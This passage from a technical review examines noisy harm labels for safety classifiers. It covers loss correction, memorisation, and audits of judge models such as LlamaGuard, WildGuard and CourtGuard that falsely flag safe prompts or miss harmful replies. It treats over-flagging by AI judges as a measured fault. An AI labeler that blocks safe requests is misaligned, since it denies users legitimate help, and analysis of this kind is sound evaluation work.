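A weak labeler's mistakes depend on what an example contains, unlike injected flips. To imitate a weak labeler, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on clean images for only ten passes, flattened its predicted probabilities and sampled each label from them. On CIFAR-10, only 40% of these labels were correct. The table gives the test error of networks trained on them. Distillation, in the last column, first trains a network on the gold labels alone and then mixes its predictions with the noisy labels.

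| Gold images | Gold labels alone | No correction | GLC | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 62.9% | 28.3% | 26.9% | 60.4% |
| 2,500 (5%) | 39.6% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.3% | 25.9% | 19.2% | 17.8% |

With 60% of the labels wrong, the network trained without correction had an error rate of only 28%. The random draw spread the wrong labels over nine classes, so the right class probably remained the most common label for most kinds of image. This left little room for a correction to improve the results, and GLC gained 1.4 points with 500 gold images. It gained 6.7 points with 5,000, but distillation did better at that size. The uncorrected network also trained on the gold images, so GLC's gains come from the correction, not the extra data.

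Mistakes from a cautious harm labeler would be harder to handle than the artificial errors in these experiments. With only two classes, every mislabeled example of one class gets the other class's label. A judge model that returns its most likely verdict, instead of a random draw, will also tend to repeat the same mistake on similar prompts. A model trained without correction would then learn that mistake, and a single T would describe it poorly.

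Patrini and colleagues used Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs whose label errors are real instead of injected. Since T came from curated labels, estimating it should have been a minor problem, but forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 curated images alone gave 75.2%. The best result, 80.4%, came from training on the million noisily labelled images with forward correction and then on the curated images. They did not have time to try the same sequence without the correction, so how much it contributed to the improvement is unknown.

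Hendrycks and colleagues reached 80.7% with GLC and 79.0% with forward correction, using the same curated images and a somewhat different training procedure. With much smaller gold sets, GLC beat distillation by a wide margin, since a few gold labels are enough to estimate T roughly but not to train a reliable classifier. The margin narrowed as the sets grew.

### Why a perfect matrix is not enough

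Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested whether an inaccurate T explains poor results from noise correction. They corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, gave forward correction the exact T, and trained for 800 passes over the data, compared with 120 in their standard runs. With correction, accuracy on clean test images peaked early, above that of uncorrected training, and then fell until the two were about equal.

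They trace the collapse to memorisation, which the running example illustrates. For a prompt labelled "unsafe", the forward-corrected loss is −log(0.20 + 0.78q), where q is the predicted probability of harm. This loss falls steadily from 1.61 at q = 0 to 0.02 at q = 1. If the network can tell the prompt apart from all the others, it minimises its loss by predicting harm with certainty, even when the label is a false alarm. Likewise, for a prompt labelled "safe", the loss is lowest at q = 0. The memorised predictions therefore repeat the recorded labels, as they would without correction.

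Their general rule is that a model that has memorised a label predicts the class most likely to have produced it. An "unsafe" label has probability 1 − β = 0.98 if the prompt is harmful and α = 0.20 if it is safe, so the model still predicts "unsafe". It would predict "safe" only if α were larger than 1 − β, which would mean the labeler was worse than chance. With two classes and a labeler better than chance, even a perfect T therefore cannot correct memorised labels. Giving borderline prompts their own α does not help either, because 0.65 is still below 0.98.

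At higher flip rates, the rule can help forward correction. If 60% of cats are labelled "dog" and 60% of dogs are labelled "cat", the lowest-loss prediction for a memorised example labelled "dog" is "cat", which is right more often than not. Experiments with flip rates above one half can therefore make forward correction look more robust than it would be at an α of 0.20.

Memorising the labels lowers the training loss. In the running example with uniform noise, a network that gave every prompt its true probability of harm would have an average corrected loss of about 0.42 on the training set, while one that memorised every label would have a loss of 0.15. Forward correction does shrink the updates from doubtful "unsafe" labels, but Feng and colleagues call this softening an illusion. Each update still raises the predicted probability of harm, q, and the reduction gets smaller as q rises.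 The update is about a sixth of its ordinary size when q is 0.05 and two thirds when q is 0.50. Only the "safe" labels on similar prompts keep the prediction down, and they stop doing so once the network can treat each prompt separately.

The paper analyses the end state by assuming that memorised mistakes are as common on new examples as they were in training. The filter in the running example would then block 20% of safe prompts. Without memorisation, even an uncorrected filter would let through every plainly safe prompt, so memorisation would do more harm here than leaving out the correction. Raising the cut-off afterwards would not help, because the filter would assign full confidence to every mistake.

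The experiments used image networks and very long training. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model for only a few passes over the data, so the collapse may be milder or may not have time to occur.

### Prompts with few near copies

Memorisation matters less for common requests, because a dataset contains many versions of them with separately drawn labels. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, studied how the number of copies changes the value of a correction. In this analysis, each copy of a text has an independent noisy label, and a network that memorises the labels reproduces their proportions. If two of three labels are "unsafe", it predicts "unsafe" two thirds of the time.

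Liu proved that loss correction very probably improves on memorisation for texts that appear often, but has a non-negligible chance of making the predictions worse for texts that appear rarely.

Suppose, for example, that both flip rates are 20% and a safe prompt that appears three times gets two "unsafe" labels, which happens about 10% of the time. A model that memorises these labels gives the prompt a 67% probability of being harmful. Correcting that figure for the flip rates gives (0.67 − 0.20)/0.60, or 78%, which is further from the truth. The correction amplifies the chance error because three labels are too few to give a reliable frequency.

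With the running example's rates, the same three labels give (0.67 − 0.20)/0.78, or 60%. This is slightly better than memorisation if the prompt is safe and slightly worse if it is harmful. When labels lean towards "unsafe", part of the risk of correcting rare texts therefore shifts to harmful requests with unusual wording.

Common texts affect overall accuracy much more than rare ones. By Liu's lower bound, the extra error from memorising one text grows at least in proportion to its noise rate and to the square of its share of the dataset. A correction can therefore improve average performance while worsening performance on rare prompts. Liu adds that rare examples may also have noisier labels, because they are harder to recognise. Harmless requests with alarming and unusual wording are likely to have both problems, so a developer has to measure performance on them separately.

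### Remedies for memorisation

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the early peak. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak to networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual labels. They located it with clean test labels, but a developer may not have many of these. Patrini and colleagues instead held out 10% of the noisy data and calculated the corrected loss on it during training. Since the network never trains on these labels, the held-out loss should start to rise when memorisation begins. A developer with enough gold labels could keep some out of training and use them for the same check.

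Toner and Storkey propose a lower bound on the training loss. Noisy labels are partly random, so a network cannot fit them perfectly without memorising some of them, and a training loss below a certain level is evidence of memorisation. In the running example that level is 0.42, as calculated above. The level depends on how the errors are distributed as well as their average rate. In the two-group version, where α is 5% for clear prompts and 65% for borderline ones, it falls to 0.27. A developer who assumed uniform noise would set the bound too high and could stop learning before the network had fitted the real pattern.

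Feng and colleagues combined forward correction with two other safeguards: a pretrained encoder, which had already learned to represent images without using labels, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a comparison to DivideMix, which tries to identify wrong labels and treats those examples as unlabelled.

| Method | 20% random flips | 50% random flips | 80% random flips | 40% flips between similar classes |
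|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.8% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 85.0% |
| Forward correction | 86.8% | 79.8% | 63.3% | 87.2% |
| Mixup without correction | 95.6% | 87.1% | 71.6% | not reported |
| Forward, Mixup and a frozen encoder | 88.1% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 80.2% |
| Forward, Mixup and further training of the encoder | 95.6% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 93.1% |
| DivideMix | 96.1% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 93.4% |

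The paper describes the combined methods as fully competitive with methods that select clean examples. This is true with 20% random flips and with flips between similar classes, but DivideMix is well ahead with 50% and 80% random flips. At 20%, Mixup without any correction does as well as the best combination, so the result is weak evidence that correction helps. Forward correction alone helps noticeably only in the last column, where the flips have a direction, as the theory predicts.

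Collecting several labels for each example costs more but addresses the cause directly. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction with the true T rose steadily and approached that of an ideal method that discards every wrong label. The probabilities from forward correction were also much better calibrated.

The benefit for borderline prompts could be large. Suppose a safe borderline prompt has ten independent labels, each with a 65% chance of being "unsafe". An uncorrected filter that memorised the proportions of these labels would block the prompt 75% of the time. A filter corrected with the group's own flip rates would block it 9% of the time, because at least nine of the ten labels would have to be "unsafe". But ten labels from the same judge model are unlikely to be independent, and if they all repeat the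 same mistake, they provide no more information than a single label.

Early stopping and limiting the loss protect against accidental errors in individual labels, but much less against a consistent bias. If a labeler flags most harmless questions that contain the word "kill" as unsafe, the network can learn that association as a general pattern well before it memorises individual examples. The remedy for this kind of error is a better estimate of the flip rates for such questions.

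### How language models' errors differ from injected noise

Ye, Shah and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* that labels from language models contain a good deal of this patterned error. They had Llama-3-70b, an openly available language model, label SemEval, a dataset about how the meanings of words in a sentence are related. About half of the model's labels were wrong, and the researchers compared these errors with noise injected at about the same overall rate.

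The injected errors were about equally common in every class. In the simpler schemes, they either spread evenly over the wrong classes or always changed the label to the next class on the list. The language model's accuracy varied much more from class to class, and its wrong labels tended to fall on related classes. A transition matrix can represent both patterns, but Ye and colleagues also conclude that the model's errors depend more on context, which a single matrix cannot represent.

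Three language models showed similar patterns of error. Shared mistakes of this kind are the ones that agreement between labelers cannot reveal.

Ye and colleagues propose SiDyP, a method that corrects labels one text at a time. It first trains a classifier on the noisy labels and tracks how far each text's representation stays from those of other texts with the same label, since wrongly labelled texts tend to stay further away. It then sets aside the most suspicious texts and lists possible true labels for them, using the labels of their nearest neighbours among the remaining texts. A second model learns to recover the true label from the noisy label and the text, and its predictions gradually narrow down the list.

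SiDyP improved a classifier based on BERT, a small pretrained language model, on four language tasks. The average gain was 7.21% when the labeling model had seen no examples of the task and 7.30% when it had seen a few. SiDyP beat five earlier methods in every experiment, both on labels from five language models and on other kinds of noise. These gains suggest that correction for individual texts can work on machine-made labels.

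Like the estimator based on clusterability, SiDyP assumes that texts with similar meanings usually belong to the same class. With harm labels, it would therefore be vulnerable to the same two problems: harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and false alarms that cluster together.

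## Audits of real harm labels

An audit of harm labels compares a sample of recorded labels with a careful second judgement of the same texts. If it reports the errors and the total for each true class, the class-wise flip rates α and β can be calculated directly. Published audits often report percentages of the whole sample instead, and some use samples that are far from typical. Calculated from these audits, α ranges from 3% to 60%, and several labelers lean towards "safe".

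### A judge that leans towards "unsafe"

Lin and colleagues used a small Mistral model, fine-tuned on human verdicts, to judge audio models' replies to harmful requests. To check the judge, annotators labelled 500 of the replies without knowing which model had produced each one, whether the researchers' defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
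| Annotators: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Annotators: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

This gives an α of 43/314, or 13.7%, and a β of 3/186, or 1.6%. The ranges from sampling error alone are roughly 10% to 18% for α and 0.3% to 4.6% for β. Lin and colleagues emphasise that false alarms outnumber misses by 14 to 1. The ratio of the two rates is lower, about 8.5 to 1, because the sample has more safe replies than unsafe ones.

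The sample was stratified, meaning the researchers drew replies separately from several groups. These covered five models, each with and without the defence, plus two kinds of attack on one of the models. The pooled α is therefore an average weighted by the number of safe replies in each group. Suppose 182 of the safe replies came from defended models and had an α of 20%, while the other 132 had an α of 5%. The pooled α would be 13.7%, which is wrong for both groups.

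The sample's mix may have been unusual. The judge flagged 45% of the sample but only about 24% of replies on the study's main benchmark, averaged over the same five models with and without the defence. If the researchers drew flagged replies more often than others, the raw counts overstate α and understate β. Reweighting the table to a 24% flagged share gives an α of 5.7% and a β of 4.1%, which removes most of the lean. If they instead drew more replies to difficult attacks, the raw rates may be right for those attacks. Lin and colleagues list the groups but not their sizes, so we can't tell from the counts how the sample was drawn.

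The 13.7% does not apply to other data, even within the same study. On one set of spoken requests, the judge flagged only 0.58% of a defended model's replies. A judge that is better than chance flags at least a share α of any set, so this judge's α on those replies was at most about 0.6%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that their reported attack success rates, the shares of replies that the judge labels unsafe, are upper bounds on the shares that are truly unsafe. At the raw flip rates, this holds on average if fewer than 89% of replies are truly unsafe. At the reweighted rates, the limit drops to 58%, which still covers nearly all of their results.

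### When an audit reports shares of all items

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three chatbots on harmful requests in English and Hausa. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked 933 of the 1,440 replies (65%) unsafe. Two experts annotated 270 replies drawn at random, so the flip rates need no reweighting. But how the errors are expressed matters a great deal because so many of the replies are unsafe.

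Suppose an audit of 270 such replies reported 4% false positives and 10% false negatives, both as shares of the whole sample. That is 11 false positives and 27 false negatives. If the judge flagged 175 replies, then 175 − 11 + 27, or 191, were truly unsafe and 79 were truly safe. So α is 11/79 and β is 27/191. Both are about 14%, so the judge has no lean, even though the shares of the whole sample make it seem more than twice as likely to miss harm as to raise a false alarm.

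*Paved with True Intents* re-annotated WildGuardMix, but its figures are harder to convert to class-wise flip rates because they are shares of all the prompts. New annotators moved 12.3% of the prompts from harmful to safe and 15.2% from safe to harmful. If the new labels are correct, the first figure counts the original false alarms and the second counts the misses. If the new labels also split the prompts evenly, α is about 25% and β is about 30%. The original labels lean towards "unsafe" only if fewer than about 45% of the prompts are truly safe. Whatever the split, at least one of the two rates is 27.5% or higher, because the overall share of changed labels is 27.5% and is a weighted average of the two.

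Those rates describe hard prompts. To find these prompts, the researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the dataset, ran them on the rest and kept prompts whose average predicted chance of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65.

### Labelers that lean in different directions

Language models used as annotators can err heavily in either direction. In the preprint *Two Wrongs, No Right*, independent researcher Kotte (2026) had three small models label tweets from the public benchmark TweetEval and compared their labels with the benchmark's own. The table gives the flip rates under a plain prompt.

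| Model | Hate speech: α | Hate speech: β | Offensive language: α | Offensive language: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 23.9% | 31.6% | 3.1% | 72.9% |
| Mistral | 60.4% | 5.1% | 16.5% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 53.3% | 6.5% | 18.1% | 26.3% |

Kotte describes Zephyr as lenient, and Mistral and Qwen as overcorrecting. In the table, those last two models lean towards the harmful label for hate speech but away from it for offensive language. A developer who used Mistral's α for hate speech to correct labels for offensive language would therefore push those labels in the wrong direction.

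Zephyr's results on hate speech show why the total number of flags is a poor check. It flagged 43.0% of the tweets, exactly the share labelled hateful in TweetEval. But it missed about 68 hateful tweets and flagged about 68 harmless ones, so the errors cancelled in the total.

Kotte also tried three other prompts. Adding language about safety, fairness and avoiding harm lowered the share of tweets that Mistral flagged as hate speech from 75.2% to 70.0%, although such language might seem likely to make a model flag more. Asking for brief reasoning lowered the share to 65.0%, which was still 22 points too high. A new prompt can change the flip rates without eliminating the errors, so a developer who edits the prompt has to measure the rates again.

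These models have about seven billion parameters and are well behind current ones, so the sizes of their errors are a poor guide to those of newer judges. Kotte also treated TweetEval's labels as correct. If the benchmark's definition of hate speech is narrower than the one Mistral applies, some of the 60% reflects that difference.

Suleymanov and colleagues compare labelers built for safety work. Three annotators used the safety policy of the industry body MLCommons to label chatbot replies that earlier researchers had obtained with nine attack methods. The study reports recall (1 − β) and specificity (1 − α) for more than twenty labelers. CourtGuard is the team's own debate system, and most of the others in this selection are openly available safety filters.

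| Labeler | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 16.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 6.9% | 9.9% |
| JailJudge, fine-tuned | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B | 10.9% | 4.3% |
| CourtGuard with Llama-3-70B | 6.3% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 14.1% | 96.5% |

The two CourtGuard rows use the same policy, the same replies and a single round of debate. They differ only in the underlying language model, yet their labels lean in opposite directions. A team that upgrades its judge's model can therefore go from over-flagging to under-flagging without changing the policy.

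ShieldGemma 9B flagged safe replies more often than unsafe ones, but this may reflect its setup for this test more than its ordinary use. The comparison also favours some labelers. The researchers designed CourtGuard themselves, and they acknowledge that GPT-OSS-Safeguard's prompt was built around the same MLCommons categories the annotators followed. Filters trained on other policies may have been applying those policies correctly when they disagreed with the annotators.

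### Audits of whole datasets

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) report that existing labels lean strongly towards "unsafe". Their employer, FutureAGI, sells safety filters and made the one the paper describes. The researchers assembled 48,218 texts, mainly from public datasets on toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection (attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input). Their manual checks suggested that many of the original labels came from matching keywords. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose a new label for every text, with reasons.

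The new labels differed from the old ones for 20.9% of the texts. The old labels leaned strongly towards "unsafe", since 9,738 texts changed from unsafe to safe and only 341 changed the other way. The published class totals are 27,108 safe texts and 21,110 unsafe ones. If these totals describe the relabelled data, as seems likely, α was 36% and β was 1.6%. If they describe the original labels, the relabelled data has more safe texts, and α was 27% and β was 2.9%.

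The disagreement rate for the 17,004 images was nearly the same, at 20.3%, but without the lean. Gemini would have changed 2,104 of them to safe and 1,353 to unsafe. α is between 18% and 20% and β between 20% and 25%, again depending on what the class totals describe.

Avinash and colleagues rejected Gemini's changes from unsafe to safe for images, so that they would keep every unsafe example. If Gemini was right about those 2,104 images, this rule removed the misses but kept the false alarms, which made labels that had no clear lean before lean towards "unsafe".

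All these figures rely on reference labels from a language model, which is their main weakness. The researchers audited samples of the model's proposed changes over several rounds but give no error rate. Moderate errors would not remove the lean towards "unsafe". The α of 36% would fall to 31% if a fifth of the 9,738 changes to safe were mistaken, and to 22% if half were.

The researchers also had a commercial reason to trust the new labels. The 48,218 texts include the test set, so a filter was both trained and tested on Gemini's labels. Some of its reported lead over rival filters may therefore come from learning patterns in Gemini's labels.

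Suleymanov and colleagues used CourtGuard to look for errors in existing datasets and found the opposite error, harmful replies labelled "safe". In one case from JailJudge, a collection of attempts to get round chatbots' safeguards, a chatbot playing a character said it was glad to help write a fake news article that would cause panic. The reply is labelled "safe", but the researchers argue that it breaks the MLCommons policy. They report similar cases in HarmBench, another collection of attacks.

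These examples show that the datasets label some harmful texts as safe, but they cannot be used to estimate a flip rate. The researchers examined texts that CourtGuard had flagged and the dataset had not, so any error they found was of this kind. Estimating α would require the same check on texts that the dataset had flagged and CourtGuard had passed.

Low agreement with a dataset's labels is not evidence of a lean towards "unsafe", because the rate can be just as low when the labelers miss harmful replies as when the dataset flags too many. On a sample from BeaverTails, a large dataset of chatbot replies, the best labeler in the study agreed with only 80% of the labels, and LlamaGuard 4 agreed with 50%.

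### Whether the errors gather in certain texts

Under class-conditional noise, every safe reply is equally likely to be wrongly labelled unsafe. In the audit by Lin and colleagues, all 43 false alarms were refusals that stayed on the dangerous topic. Class-conditional noise would be unlikely to produce this pattern unless nearly all the safe replies were such refusals. Even if 93% of them were, the chance that all 43 false alarms would fall among them is below 5%.

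How much this clustering damages a correction depends on the total number of safe replies of this kind, which Lin and colleagues do not report. If there were 200 among the 314, their α would be 22%, and a single rate for all safe replies would be a tolerable approximation. If there were 60, their α would be 72%. At about 77 replies, α reaches the corrected cut-off of 0.56. If there were fewer, a filter trained on these labels would tend to block such replies even after a correction that used the pooled rate.

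Errors were also uneven in the WildGuardMix re-annotation, which moved 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts. Adversarial prompts hide a request behind a device such as a role-play or a cover story. These percentages appear to be shares of all the prompts in each group, although *Paved with True Intents* describes them as shares of the prompts originally labelled safe. About 70% of the prompts were adversarial, and weighting the two figures accordingly gives the 15.2% reported for the whole set. The comparison covers only missed harms, so it shows that β varies with the text but not how α varies.

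The same study examined the errors of a classifier trained on the new labels. On two sets with many adversarial prompts, nearly two thirds or more of the errors were missed harms. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the errors were more evenly divided between missed harms and false alarms, and many of the false alarms came from words associated with harm. In a few of these cases, the classifier correctly described the user's harmless goal but still labelled the prompt harmful.

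Labelers do not always fail on safe text that resembles harmful text. Suleymanov and colleagues included XSTest, a benchmark that uses safe prompts that look harmful to expose over-refusal. WildGuard matched 97% of its labels and GPT-OSS-Safeguard matched 98%, but both matched only 66% of the labels on ToxicChat.

XSTest is well known, and developers may have trained filters on similar examples. ToxicChat also defines toxicity in its own way, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, a developer who verified only textbook lookalikes, such as questions about killing a computer process, could get a reassuring α and miss the real conversations where most of the disagreement occurs.

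Together, the audits make a single α for all safe text hard to defend. They are less helpful for choosing a replacement, because they describe where errors are most common but don't count the safe texts there that the labeler got right. A developer who wants a separate rate for borderline text has to collect those counts.

### How far to trust the gold labels

Each of these rates is calculated as if a second judgement were the truth. The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* were six university students who had taken courses in language processing. They first labelled 30 shared prompts to settle on a common standard, then spent a median of 57 seconds on each prompt. They could withdraw prompts that were too unclear, and the researchers removed 11% of the annotations, mostly for this reason. Kappa was only 0.55 even after these removals.

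That kappa implies an error rate of about 13% for each annotator, by the formula of Bucarelli and colleagues. If those errors are independent of the errors in the original labels, they explain part of the 27.5% disagreement, and the original labels are wrong for about 20% of these prompts. That rate is still high, but it is more than a quarter lower than the disagreement rate.

A majority vote among three such annotators would lower their error rate from 13% to about 5% if they erred independently. But only 225 of the 1,275 prompts had more than one annotation, so the gold label for each of the other 82% is a single student's judgment.

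There is some evidence that the new labels are better than the old ones. The researchers trained two otherwise identical classifiers on the same prompts, one with the original labels and one with the new. The new labels raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811 on other safety benchmarks. The gain is small, and the labels in those benchmarks are also doubtful. Some of the researchers work at Nvidia and Adobe, and Nvidia publishes one of the safety filters the study compares, though this test compared only labels.

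Annotators agreed much more on the attack replies that Suleymanov and colleagues used, with a kappa of 0.786. They judged complete replies against a written policy, whereas the students had to infer a purpose from prompts chosen for their difficulty. High agreement on one kind of text therefore doesn't justify trusting gold labels on another.

The table from Lin and colleagues offers a way to check their annotators. If the annotators had wrongly called 5% of the safe replies unsafe, independently of the judge's verdict, about 14 of the replies that the judge passed would have shown up as misses, but only three did. Either the annotators rarely made this mistake, or they made it on replies that the judge also wrongly called unsafe, where comparing the two sets of labels cannot reveal it.

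Hiding the recorded label from reviewers makes them less likely to repeat its mistakes. Lin and colleagues and *Paved with True Intents* both hid it. In the audits of *Protect* and CourtGuard, people reviewed a change that a model had already proposed, and for *Protect* they also read the model's reasons. These reviewers may have approved labels they would not have chosen themselves because the argument seemed plausible. The figures from blinded audits therefore deserve more weight, even though their samples are much smaller.

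Some texts cannot be given a single correct label, however careful the annotators are. The students used four levels, from completely safe to completely harmful, and most of their disagreements were between neighbouring levels. Two of these neighbours are "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", so reducing the scale to two labels turns a disagreement between them into one between safe and harmful.

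Suppose ten careful judges read a prompt and four call it harmful. Its clean posterior is then about 0.40, and recording only "safe" as the gold label discards that information. A cautious labeler who flags the prompt counts as wrong, even though four of the ten judges agree. If a gold set contains many such prompts, the measured α mixes real false alarms with reasonable disagreement. Keeping every judge's vote would let a developer estimate α separately on the prompts that all the judges called "safe", where an "unsafe" label is most clearly a mistake.

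## Corrections tried on toxicity and safety data

No study appears to have used forward, backward or gold loss correction to train a model on over-flagged harm labels and then measured whether it refused fewer safe requests. The closest is a 2021 test of forward correction on toxicity labels, but its estimated flip rates lean towards "safe". Other researchers have changed suspect labels or given disputed texts a separate label, without correcting the loss.

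### Forward correction on toxic comments

Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, used Civil Comments, a set of almost two million online comments. Several people rated each comment, and its label is the share who called it toxic. The researchers kept these human labels for 46,232 comments and treated them as clean. They gave another 878,620 comments noisy labels, each the average prediction of nine BERT models trained briefly on other comments.

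They then trained toxicity classifiers in five ways:

- **Clean** used only the human labels.
- **Naive** used all the labels and ignored the difference between them.
- **One-hot** told the network which kind of label each comment had.
- **Multi-head** gave the network a separate output for each kind of label.
- **Loss correction** applied forward correction to the noisy labels and the ordinary loss to the clean ones, as gold loss correction does.

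The clean, naive and one-hot classifiers all had an AUC between 94.2% and 94.3%, and multi-head reached 94.7%. The researchers plot loss correction's AUC at this stage but do not give the number. They then trained every classifier except the clean one further on the human labels, which brought the AUC of all four to between 94.86% and 94.94%.

These scores are weak evidence for or against correction. The 46,232 human labels alone were enough to come within 0.7 points of the best result, so the noisy labels could add little. AUC also measures only ranking, so a correction with a single T could remove many false alarms at a given cut-off without changing the AUC.

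The results were also sensitive to the quality of the noisy labels. When Nanda and colleagues raised the accuracy of those labels from 95% to 95.5%, further training on clean labels beat the naive method by 0.1 points instead of 0.6.

### What went wrong with the matrix

To estimate T, Nanda and colleagues averaged the noisy labels of comments that people had found clearly toxic or clearly non-toxic. They counted a comment as clearly non-toxic if it had no "toxic" votes and clearly toxic if at least 90% of its votes were "toxic". They didn't require a unanimous "toxic" vote because too few comments had one. They estimated α at 5% and β at 40%, and call the 40% estimate fairly noisy.

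The 40% is probably also too high. Most comments had only four or six voters, so some votes were unanimous by chance. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, four voters will all call it toxic 24% of the time, and it then counts as clearly toxic. A perfectly calibrated model would still label it 0.70, which the estimate treats as a 30% chance of a flip. Nanda and colleagues report that their noisy labels were broadly calibrated except at the extremes, so for most comments there may have been little bias to correct.

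Correction distorts labels that are already calibrated. With the estimated rates, forward correction solves 0.05 + 0.55q = p, where p is the noisy label and q is the corrected probability. A comment that half of people find toxic has a calibrated label of 0.5, which becomes 0.82 after correction, and any label below 0.05 becomes 0.

Nanda and colleagues noticed the second effect. A prediction of 0% for a comment with a noisy label becomes 5% before the loss is calculated, and the cross-entropy loss is far smaller for a mistaken 5% than for a mistaken 0%. Because most comments are non-toxic, the network learned to give probabilities much closer to zero. The clean labels limited this somewhat, since their loss involves no conversion, and the problem was much worse without them. They present this as an informal observation, but it follows from the formula.

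The fairness results bear more directly on over-flagging. The researchers used three measures of bias for 13 identity groups, defined by race, religion, sexuality or gender. Two were versions of AUC. One used only comments that mention a group, and the other compared non-toxic comments that mention it with toxic comments that do not. The classifiers trained further on clean labels did best on both, but they also had the highest overall AUC.

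The third measure was how often a non-toxic comment that mentions a group scores as more toxic than a non-toxic comment that mentions none. For an unbiased classifier, this would be 50%. It was between 67.7% and 68.2% for every classifier, and the one trained only on clean labels was the least biased by a small margin. Loss correction with a single T could hardly have helped, because this measure also depends only on ranking. Changing the ranking would take a separate α for the comments that mention each group, which the study did not try. The study also did not count borderline comments separately, and its estimate of T left out the comments on which voters disagreed.

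### If the labels had leaned the other way

With an α of 5% and a β of 40%, correction lowers the cut-off on the noisy posterior from 0.50 to 0.325, so the classifier flags more text. Swapping the rates, to an α of 40% and a β of 5%, raises the cut-off to 0.675, so the classifier flags less. A mistaken matrix would then cause missed harms instead of false alarms. If calibrated labels were corrected with the swapped rates, a text that half of judges find harmful would get a probability of harm of only 0.18.

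Swapping the rates also reduces the network's penalty for calling everything safe. Under the original matrix, a confident "safe" prediction on a comment labelled "toxic" has a loss of 3.0, but with the rates swapped and α at 40%, the loss is 0.92. The lower penalty is right if 40% of safe texts really do get an "unsafe" label, but if α is an overestimate, it leads the network to miss harmful texts.

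The more important rate for over-cautious labels, α, would be easier to estimate in one respect, because it is estimated from safe text, which is usually plentiful. The estimate of β relies on toxic comments, which are rare in this dataset. But estimating α from unanimously safe texts would leave out borderline ones and so understate it, as anchor points do.

### Changing suspect labels without gold labels

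Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, looked for wrong labels in real safety datasets without using any verified ones. Zhu had earlier helped to devise the clusterability estimator, which infers flip rates from the labels of near neighbours, and the method builds on it:

1. Represent each text with a pretrained sentence encoder and apply that estimator to get T and the true class shares.
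2. Calculate from these how many of the "safe" labels and how many of the "unsafe" labels are wrong.
3. Score each text by how far its neighbours' labels support its own, and treat the lowest-scoring texts in each class as errors, up to the number from the second step.
4. Change those labels and train an ordinary classifier on the result.

So T determines how many labels to change but doesn't alter the training loss. The researchers built 11 datasets, seven from Civil Comments and four from collections of chatbot conversations. The table gives the datasets' estimated flip rates and the share of labels changed.

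| Dataset | α | β | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 29.7% | 22.7% | 4.8% |
| Severe toxicity | 26.5% | 35.7% | 5.4% |
| Obscene | 36.9% | 27.4% | 2.2% |
| Sexually explicit | 34.1% | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| Identity attack | 27.1% | 17.9% | 5.7% |
| Insult | 30.4% | 22.0% | 4.4% |
| Threat | 32.9% | 18.4% | 4.0% |
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 4.5% |
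| Anthropic Harmless | 49.8% | 50.2% | 15.1% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 12.4% |

Eight of the 11 datasets appear to lean towards "unsafe", but the rates for toxicity cannot be right for the full dataset. If 29.7% of the truly non-toxic comments were labelled "toxic", and an even larger share of the truly toxic ones, more than 29.7% of all comments would have that label. Only 14% do. The researchers may have estimated T on a sample with more toxic comments, or the equations may have fitted poorly. In either case, a developer who used these rates for forward correction would be using the wrong matrix.

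The estimates for conversations have a different weakness. In the first release of *BeaverTails* (2023), nearly every question has three or more different replies. The nearest neighbours of a question-reply pair are therefore likely to be the same question with other replies, some harmful and some not. The estimator would count these differences in harmfulness as label noise.

The crowdworkers' agreement rate suggests that this happened. On the larger release, they agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" 81.7% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 10% of the time if their errors are independent and equally common in both directions. A majority of three would then be wrong about 3% of the time, whereas the estimated α and β imply that 13% of the labels are wrong. Errors the crowdworkers share could explain some of that gap.

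Anthropic Harmless is an extreme case. The original data records which of two conversations is less harmful, and Zhu and colleagues labelled that one "safe" and the other "unsafe". They attribute the near-random matrix to pairs in which both conversations are harmful. The two conversations usually differ only in the last reply, so each is also likely to have the other, which has the opposite label, as a neighbour.

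*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that the more common problem is pairs in which both replies are safe. GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of the rejected replies in a related Anthropic dataset safe, and 6.6% of the chosen ones unsafe. If those verdicts are right, labelling every rejected reply "unsafe" gives an α of 48% and a β of 34%. In preference pairs from SafeRLHF, the same model judged 82.2% of the chosen replies unsafe and 2.1% of the rejected ones safe, which would give an α of 11% and a β of 46%. Turning preferences into harm labels can therefore make the labels lean strongly towards either "unsafe" or "safe".

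### What people thought of the changes

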